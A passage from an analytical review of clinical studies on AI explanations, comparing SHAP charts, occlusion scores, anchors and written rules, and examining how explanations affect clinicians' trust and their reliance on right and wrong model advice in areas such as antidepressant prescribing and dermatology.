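Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians value explanations more because they make diagnoses and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. Earlier focus groups support part of this idea. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed SHAP displays to 21 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. Physicians wanted help assessing patients and deciding whom to see first. Nurses wanted information they could act on, such as an alert to an important change or evidence to justify calling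 a physician. Nurses also tended to prefer simpler, fixed displays, while physicians liked displays they could explore.

None of the three explanations in the deterioration survey includes a next step for the nurse. A nurse might find an explanation clear but unimportant if the protocol requires the same response to every alert. A short rule might help a nurse justify a call to a physician, but the survey didn't test this.

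Other differences between the two groups could also explain the result. Sixteen of the 21 nurses worked in Wisconsin, while ten of the 17 people who said they were physicians worked in Chicago, and the before-and-after comparison did not adjust for hospital. Eleven of those 17 physicians were still in training. A senior nurse in the Australian interviews by Rahman and colleagues thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff, so training status may matter as well as profession.

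The similar effect on trust fits earlier interviews with 17 hospital clinicians about a deterioration model. According to the review *Bridging the Gap*, nurses and the clinicians who prescribe treatment had largely the same views on trust, but the link between understanding a model and trusting it depended partly on profession.

### A survey without false alarms

All five patients had a high predicted risk and looked seriously ill to the physician who checked them. The clinicians never saw an alert for a patient who was about to recover or a case where the model missed a patient in danger. On a real ward, most alerts are for patients who do not deteriorate. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), whose training procedure Brown and colleagues followed, note in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* that such models have high false positive rates.

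*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a similar model that American hospitals already use. In past records from 21 hospitals, 14.2% of scores above the high-risk threshold preceded death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, as did 9.0% of scores above the moderate-risk threshold. The remaining alerts were not necessarily all mistakes, since some patients may have avoided intensive care because staff treated them in time.

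The survey's feature-importance method would not work on eCARTv5 either, because it relies on gradients. eCARTv5 combines many decision trees, whose predictions stay flat and then jump, so the gradients are zero almost everywhere. A hospital that wanted a similar chart would need another method, such as SHAP, which the survey did not test.

More trust is helpful only if it goes to the right alerts. About 14 of every 100 eCARTv5 scores above the high-risk threshold preceded deterioration, so an explanation that raised trust equally in all of them would also raise it in the roughly 86 that did not. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose less accurately with feature-based explanations of wrong advice than with no advice. A helpful explanation would lower trust in some ward alerts, and a survey in which every patient looks seriously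 ill cannot show whether any of the three explanation types does that.

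## Ordering blood before surgery: is it the content or the presentation?

Clinicians in both the ward survey and the German heart-failure interviews saw feature importance in a chart and the anchor in plain text, so they may have preferred the format rather than the information. Ten of the 15 heart-failure professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the SHAP chart's bars and colours. Barda and colleagues, who designed SHAP displays for a children's intensive care unit, treat content and presentation as separate decisions. They define presentation to include the units an explanation uses, how it groups them, how much it shows at once, and whether it uses words or pictures. A SHAP chart and a plain-text anchor differ in nearly all of these.

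### SHAP with a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested whether doctors follow advice more closely when SHAP scores come with a clinical interpretation. The 2025 experiment included 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products for patients before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the model's output and decided again. One display showed only the model's result, another added SHAP scores, and a third added both SHAP scores and the clinical interpretation. Every participant rated all three displays, each of which came with six cases.

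The researchers measured acceptance as weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{model's advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

The score measures reliance, from 0 if the doctor ignored the advice to 1 if the doctor adopted it fully. The cardiologist in the invented example, who moved from 0.40 to 0.75 after seeing a prediction of 0.90, would score 0.7.

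| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0–1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (out of 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

(The first three rows are calculated from separate averages for senior doctors, fellows and residents.)

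Adding the interpretation increased reliance by about as much again as adding SHAP had. Senior doctors changed most, from giving the bare result a weight of 0.34 to giving it 0.73 with the full explanation. Residents went from 0.51 to the same 0.73. The extra material didn't make the system seem more complicated, as participants rated its complexity at just under 2 out of 5 with all three displays.

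Trust and reliance went together across the whole group, but not in the surgical departments. Doctors there reported much more trust with the full explanation than with the result alone (30.9 compared with 25.1). Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.67), while in the emergency department it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are small, so the test may have missed a real change in the surgeons' decisions. But if trust had been measured only by questionnaire, the explanation would have seemed to work equally well for everyone.

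The experiment is good evidence that a SHAP explanation alone can be improved. It can't show whether the improvement came from content or presentation, because the third display added a clinical interpretation to everything in the second. No display gave the interpretation without SHAP, so the SHAP scores may have added little to it. The weight of advice also rises whenever doctors move towards the model, even when the model is wrong.

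### The same list as a chart and as sentences

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, came closer to separating the effects of content and presentation. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and medical history. In an earlier study, British general practitioners saw a chart of how much each factor contributed to QCancer's prediction, but it did not make them trust or follow the algorithm more. They may have had trouble understanding the chart.

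Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with a simpler feature-importance method called Occlusion-1. It replaces one fact about the patient with the corresponding fact about a healthy baseline patient and records how far the prediction moves:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here *x* is the patient and *x*₋*ᵢ* is the same patient with fact *i* set to the baseline. The program that Kyrimi and colleagues built for trauma patients also removed one fact at a time.

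One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily. She has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite, and QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gives difficulty swallowing a score of 30.8 percentage points, so without that symptom her predicted risk would be 1.1%. Her age scores 28.7, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7, loss of appetite 11.3 and her weight −2.2. The six scores add up to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk. This is because each factor adds far more risk when the others are present, and Occlusion-1 counts that shared risk again for every factor. SHAP divides the shared risk between the factors so that the scores add up, but a doctor can't work out from its score for difficulty swallowing what the prediction would be if the patient could swallow normally.

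The researchers showed SHAP as a bar chart and Occlusion-1 either as a bar chart or as a list of sentences (for example, that an age of 65 rather than 40 increased the risk by 28.7%). They left out a written version of SHAP because they thought no short text could represent it fairly. That is debatable, since a sentence giving a SHAP score would be no less informative than a bar showing it. Without a written version, SHAP can be compared with the Occlusion-1 sentences only as a chart, so both the content and the format differ.

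The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students. Each compared the SHAP chart with one of the two Occlusion-1 displays, over two cases per display, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows how much higher each Occlusion-1 display scored than the SHAP chart.

| | Public: understanding | Public: trust | Students: understanding | Students: trust |
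|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 (p = 0.85) | +0.39 (p = 0.07) | +0.51 (p = 0.09) | +0.57 (p = 0.04) |
| Occlusion-1 sentences | +0.80 (p = 0.001) | +0.46 (p = 0.009) | +0.67 (p = 0.008) | +0.23 (p = 0.35) |

(The paper also prints an average trust score of 6.73 for the SHAP chart among students, which would make it their most trusted display. The text calls it the least trusted, so the number is probably a copying error.)

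Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, since only the sentences scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart on understanding in both groups. This is a reasonable reading for the public, among whom people who saw sentences rated their understanding 1.06 points higher than people who saw a chart with the same content (p = 0.03). The medical students rated the sentences 0.09 points lower than that chart, and both displays scored about half a point or more above SHAP. Only the sentences' gain over SHAP was statistically significant, but the two gains were nearly the same size. The simpler content could therefore explain the students' ratings of their understanding as well as the format does. On trust, only the simpler chart scored significantly higher than SHAP among students.

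After each case, participants also chose among four descriptions of what the percentages in the explanation meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The public did no better than chance with either method. Students did no better than chance with SHAP but chose correctly about 39% of the time with Occlusion-1. Most participants could name the factor with the largest score, so they could read the ranking but generally not the numbers. Rago and colleagues suspect that the test was too hard, but most students missed the correct answer for Occlusion-1 even though it closely resembled the instructions printed above the explanation.

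### Words, symptoms and sentences

Mental-health clinicians have also rated SHAP scores in several formats. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the transcript of a long interview and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. The program divides the interview into 15 symptom groups, has a language model summarise each part, and passes the summaries to a classifier. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated, from 1 to 5, how interpretable they found different displays of the classifier's SHAP scores.

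The standard displays did badly. A bar chart of the highest-scoring words averaged 2.18, and a transcript with coloured words averaged 2.50. A single sentence from the part of the summary that counted most towards high risk scored 4.25. A chart of symptoms with a short written account did best, at 4.32.

Most of the improvement came before the explanation was written as text. A bar chart of symptoms scored 3.71, which was 1.53 points higher than a bar chart of words. Both charts show SHAP scores as bars, so the difference must come mainly from what the bars stand for. A psychiatrist can understand "ideas of guilt" as a reason for concern, but can make much less sense of an isolated word the patient used. Replacing the symptom chart with a sentence added only another 0.54 points, and that step also changed the content, because the sentence shows evidence for high risk and leaves out evidence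 against it.

Another problem is that the written accounts may read like a colleague's reasoning while containing reasons that the classifier did not use. A language model composes each account from the high-scoring sentence, the sentences on either side of it and a quotation from the interview, and it includes the neighbouring sentences whether or not they affected the prediction. Fong and colleagues asked the experts about interpretability and about how well each display matched their clinical reasoning and intuition, and the new displays did better on all three. Such a match can win doctors over even when the explanation is unfaithful, as in the X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues.

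### A heat map that clinicians preferred and misread

Some charts of the same scores are easier to read than others. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, an article on the website HealthManagement, describes a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues. Their model uses six hours of measurements from an intensive-care patient to predict whether the patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The researchers drew its SHAP scores as a bar chart, a force plot (in which factors push the risk up or down from a starting value) and a heat map, all of which included time. In an online survey, 206 clinicians answered questions about the charts and rated them.

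| | Preferred by | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians preferred the heat map, the display they understood least well, and also gave it the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, averaging about 3.8. But the questions may not have been equally difficult. The average across all questions was 78%, close to the heat map's own figure, which suggests that most of the questions were about the heat map, perhaps including the hardest ones. The clinicians had also seen the charts only briefly, and a doctor who used the heat map every day might learn to read it as accurately as the other displays.

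The heat map may also have been popular partly because of its content. It showed the patient's measurements and the model's scores in one picture, while readers of the other two charts had to combine these themselves. Intensive-care staff look for trends, so they may have preferred the heat map mainly because it showed the patient's oxygen level rising hour by hour, and less for the SHAP scores.

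This matters for comparisons between SHAP and rules because SHAP charts vary. A researcher who tested the anchor against only one of these charts could have reported a different margin depending on which chart they used and whether the survey measured preference or comprehension.

### What this means for rules

Researchers can present a ranked list or a rule as either text or a graphic. Clinicians have seen all four combinations, but in separate studies.

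| | Drawn | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | SHAP charts in most of the studies | Factors listed for trauma doctors by Kyrimi and colleagues; sentences shown to medical students by Rago and colleagues |
| Rule | Decision trees tested by Bergomi and colleagues | Anchors shown to heart-failure specialists and ward clinicians |

Clinicians in Pavia rated SHAP above a rule drawn as a tree, so being written as text can't be the only reason rules rate lower. But a tree takes longer to read and contains branches that don't apply to the patient. Some laypeople in *EUCA* said that a written rule and a decision tree gave them "basically the same information". None of these studies asked clinicians to judge the same anchor both as text and as a drawing.

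When researchers compare a chart with a written rule, it is unclear which explanation the format helps. In the deterioration survey, clinicians rated their understanding of feature importance higher than their understanding of the anchor by about 5.5% of the scale. Among the public, sentences had an advantage of about 11% of the scale over a chart with the same content. If ward clinicians resembled the public, the text format would have helped the anchor, and feature importance would have won by more if both had been in writing. If they preferred pictures, as one German cardiologist did, the chart could account for the whole lead. Medical students, who are closer to clinicians than the public is, showed no difference between the two formats.

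Outside medicine, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested visual, rule-based and written explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. All three increased people's overall trust. Adding rule-based explanations raised the average total trust score from 56.4 to 59.9. But people did not report finding the system more understandable or predictable. This is weak evidence about clinicians, but it gives no reason to think the rule format itself puts people off.

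In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) tested two changes to the usual way of writing rules as lines of text, using people recruited online. One lined up the rules in a table, so that conditions on the same measurement always appeared in the same column. The other replaced symbols such as "≥" with a small strip of cells, filled to show the permitted range. Both changes let people answer questions about the rules faster without making more mistakes. Alignment had a very strong effect, and the strips had a more moderate one.

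The larger gain would apply to the whole rule models that Röber and colleagues showed to Dutch clinicians, where the same measurement appears in several rules. A single anchor has no other rules to line up with, so it could benefit only from the strips. For the invented heart-failure patient, a designer could draw one strip for NT-proBNP and one for creatinine, shade the range that satisfies the rule on each, and mark the patient's result. A cardiologist would then see at once whether the patient was just over a cut-off or far beyond it, which the written anchor doesn't show.

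That drawing would add the patient's results to the anchor, so researchers would have to add them to the written version too before they could attribute any improvement to the drawing. A hurried doctor might also mistake the filled part for the safe range, because laboratory reports often mark a test's normal range on a similar strip.

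## Antidepressant choice: what each explanation does when the model is wrong

The doctors who ordered blood before surgery followed the model's advice more closely when they saw a fuller explanation, but that only helps if the advice is good. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 American clinicians a mix of good and bad advice about antidepressants. When bad advice came with a feature-based explanation, clinicians chose worse drugs than they did with no advice. Their choices worsened less with rule-like explanations, and that decline could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't show that rules are safer.

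### Seventeen patients and four bad recommendations

Choosing an antidepressant involves a lot of trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four drugs. Of the 220 participants, 195 were psychiatrists, and a typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years. Participants each read 17 short case descriptions online and chose a drug for each patient. All the patients had already tried a common type of antidepressant without success and had a medical problem that made certain other drugs a poor choice.

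Five cases came without advice, to show how clinicians chose on their own. The other twelve came with a recommended drug, four alternatives, and predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each drug. The researchers made up all of this themselves instead of using a model. Eight recommendations were right and four were wrong, and the wrong ones came with predictions as favourable as the right ones. Each recommendation was labelled as the work of a different model, so one bad recommendation gave clinicians no reason to distrust the next.

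Five experts on psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Clinicians' score for a case was the experts' most common rating of the drug they chose. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Each clinician saw three recommendations, two right and one wrong, in each of four conditions. In the first, the recommendations had no explanation. In the second, they had a placebo, a sentence saying only that they were based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The third used a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The fourth used a heuristic-based explanation, which listed prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such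 as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

Two experienced specialists wrote the prescribing rules from their own knowledge, whereas anchors are extracted from a model. The distinction is easy to miss because Jacobs calls the specialists' rules a "rule-based explanation" in the slides for a later talk, *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*.

### How much the bad advice hurt

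Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with advice.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Someone who always chose the recommended drug would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who saw the recommendations scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them. Correct recommendations raised their average score by 0.027, which could be due to chance. Wrong ones lowered it by 0.058, which was statistically significant (p = 0.0018). Correct recommendations were twice as common, so the two effects cancelled out.

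Wrong advice pushed scores significantly below the unaided level only when it came with the feature-based explanation (p = 0.004). That drop of 0.095 is equivalent to about one clinician in ten switching from the best drug to one of the worst. With the heuristics, the drop was 0.030.

These results are only weak evidence that rules protect clinicians from bad advice better than feature importance does. The significance test compared each explanation with no advice, not with the other explanation. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a gap as large as the one between 0.262 for feature importance and 0.327 for rules would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers used for their other tests, the gap would be far from significant. Clinicians who saw the placebo, an empty sentence that told them nothing about the patient,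 scored 0.311 with wrong advice, nearly as high as those who saw the rules.

The evidence that feature-based explanations add to the harm is also weak. Clinicians who got wrong advice with no explanation had already dropped to 0.298, and the further drop to 0.262 with feature-based explanations could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that bad advice makes prescribing worse and that feature-based explanations don't prevent this. The researchers suggest that these explanations did worst because they contained less information than the heuristics and were easier to absorb, but did not test this.

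Even if the heuristics did help, the result would not carry over to anchors. Heuristics come from outside the model, so they can contradict it. If the model recommends venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease, a rule against using it in such patients gives the doctor a reason to reject the recommendation. An anchor only describes what the model does, so it could not contradict the recommendation.

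### Ratings that did not follow the choices

Jacobs also says in the slides that clinicians considered feature-importance explanations more helpful, although these explanations reduced accuracy. The published paper doesn't support the claim about helpfulness. Clinicians rated how much each recommendation helped them, from 1 to 5. When the advice was right, the average rating was 3.54 with both feature-based and heuristic-based explanations. When it was wrong, the average was 3.48 with feature-based explanations and 3.36 with heuristic-based ones. The researchers found no significant effect of explanation type in either case (p = 0.34 and p = 0.57).

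Clinicians rated wrong recommendations less helpful than right ones, a small but significant difference (3.40 compared with 3.52). Their confidence in their own choices hardly changed, at 3.67 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, so a hospital that monitored only confidence would not have learned that their prescribing had got worse.

The gap between ratings and choices was widest among clinicians who said they knew a lot about machine learning. Those who were "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful and feel more confident, while being less accurate. Carelessness by some participants could explain this. Someone picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and the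 researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and paid each a $20 gift card. If some people clicked through without reading, advice probably affects attentive clinicians more than the reported results suggest.

### More influence without more trust

In the antidepressant experiment, an explanation could make people's choices worse without changing how they felt. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap between choices and feelings when the advice was right, in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. They recruited healthcare workers online and kept the results of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's medical history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. They then saw a neural network's prediction and could revise the estimate. For one patient they saw only the prediction,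 and for another they also saw an explanation.

The explanation came from Doctor XAI, a method that Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) designed for medical histories that span several visits. It draws on a medical ontology, a structured catalogue of how diagnoses relate to each other. Participants saw the patient's past diagnoses as rows of dots. Blue dots were diagnoses that mattered to the prediction, and grey dots were irrelevant ones. Yellow dots were diagnoses the patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A short written summary repeated the main points.

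The blue dots in this display gave the same kind of information as a feature-importance explanation, but without scores or an order. The yellow dots worked more like a counterfactual. Because the display was neither a ranked list nor an if-then rule, the study can show how an explanation affects advice-taking, but not whether a list or a rule works better.

Panigutti and colleagues measured reliance as weight of advice, as in the blood-ordering experiment. The median weight was 0 without an explanation, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimate. With the explanation, the median was 0.31 (p = 0.002). A participant who started at 40% and gave the advice that weight would have ended at about 59%, because the model's prediction counted as 100%.

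Participants also rated how reliable, predictable and efficient each version of the system seemed. These trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.88), and neither did participants' confidence or intention to use the system. Many did not like the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but complained that it "took a lot of time to interpret and synthesise". With only 28 participants, the study could have missed a modest rise in trust. Still, the explanation clearly changed their estimates, an effect that a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected.

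Trust can also rise more than reliance, as it did among the surgeons in the blood-ordering experiment. People may follow advice for reasons that a trust questionnaire does not cover. One nurse in the heart-attack study wrote that such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge them. A nurse could use an explanation this way without trusting the system much.

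Every patient in the study had a heart attack, so every move towards the prediction was an improvement. Panigutti and colleagues say they still need to test wrong advice.

### Skin disease and doctors with little to lose

A newer experiment seems more reassuring. The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 153 primary care physicians were hardly affected when a model misdiagnosed skin diseases. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

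Each physician looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses, once with the model's suggestion and once without. The suggestion was wrong for two or three of the photographs. Some physicians saw only the suggested diagnosis and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image areas that mattered, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model, none of which is a ranked list of measurements or a rule.

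Without help, physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. The model's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the model's mistakes.

The results don't fully support this conclusion, because physicians who were wrong nearly nine times out of ten had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would still score zero, and the experiment would count this as resistance. The researchers also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling harmless moles from melanoma. These participants were right 69.7% of the time without help, so their accuracy could fall much further, and wrong advice with a written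 explanation lowered it by 21.1 points. The psychiatrists in the antidepressant experiment also had more accuracy to lose than the physicians, with an unaided score of 0.357.

Because the two tasks differed in difficulty, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely to be "deferential", which is some evidence that experience protects against deferring to the model. But "deferential" meant getting no case right when the model was wrong, so a student who ignored the model but could not identify the disease would also count. The label therefore partly measures skill, which may also be why deferential physicians had done worse without help.

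On average, written explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, but in the preprint that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT news article about the study, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

Written explanations may also have helped physicians to be more confident in their diagnoses when they were more accurate, which is closer to what an explanation is for. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without any help from the model.

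Physicians also generally deferred more to the model when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points, but each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of about four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

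### When an explanation should lower trust

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about a patient and the model gives the opposite answer. One of them must be right. Let *q* be the share of such disagreements in which the model is right. Let *r* be the share of right advice the doctor then follows, and *w* the share of wrong advice. The doctor's final answer is right in this share of the disagreements:

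$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model is right in 60% of disagreements and the doctor follows half of its advice, good or bad. The doctor is then right in half of those cases. An explanation that only builds trust might make the doctor follow 70% of all advice, which would raise accuracy to 54%. Always following the model would raise it to only 60%.

A better explanation might make the doctor follow 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Accuracy would again be 60%, although the doctor would follow only 52% of the advice overall, barely more than before. A questionnaire about trust might show no change. If the model were right in fewer than half of the disagreements, as could happen when a specialist uses a mediocre model, any explanation that raised trust equally in right and wrong advice would make decisions worse.

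An experiment therefore has to measure both *r* and *w*. Panigutti and colleagues measured only how people responded to right advice. The ward clinicians who rated deterioration alerts reported their trust but made no treatment decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, an ideal explanation would have raised the scores in both columns of the table, but none of the three did so by a statistically significant amount compared with no explanation.

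Researchers measure trust much more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 of which found that explanations improved it. Only six measured safety, of which two found a positive effect, two a negative one, one a mixture and one no effect. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a stronger study design for clinical decision support, in which both the model's advice and its explanation can be wrong. It compares written explanations with highlighted images, but the same design would suit a comparison of SHAP with Anchors.

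An explanation can make a doctor rely less on a wrong prediction only if it contains something the doctor can recognise as a mistake. The pneumonia researchers had good reason to reject the neural network because they had read the asthma rule and knew it was dangerous. For the patient with heart disease, a complete SHAP list could expose the mistake by showing a score of zero for heart disease, but a shortened list or an anchor might leave heart disease out.

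Comparing the recommendation with normal practice may expose a mistake more directly. *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes work with 14 American primary care providers on a prototype for choosing antidepressants. An early version included a feature-importance display and expert-written prescribing rules. The providers did not want to decide at every prediction whether to trust the model, since an appointment lasts about 20 minutes. The paper proposes explanations that clinicians can open on request and that show how a recommendation differs from the current standard of care.

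Such a comparison would have exposed the error in the venlafaxine recommendation. But it would also raise doubts about recommendations that depart from standard practice for a good reason, and it would miss any mistake the model shares with standard practice. Clinicians have to open the comparison themselves, so it would not help a doctor who sees no reason to doubt the advice. The prototype sessions were interviews and design exercises, so they did not test whether clinicians would reject more bad recommendations with the comparison.
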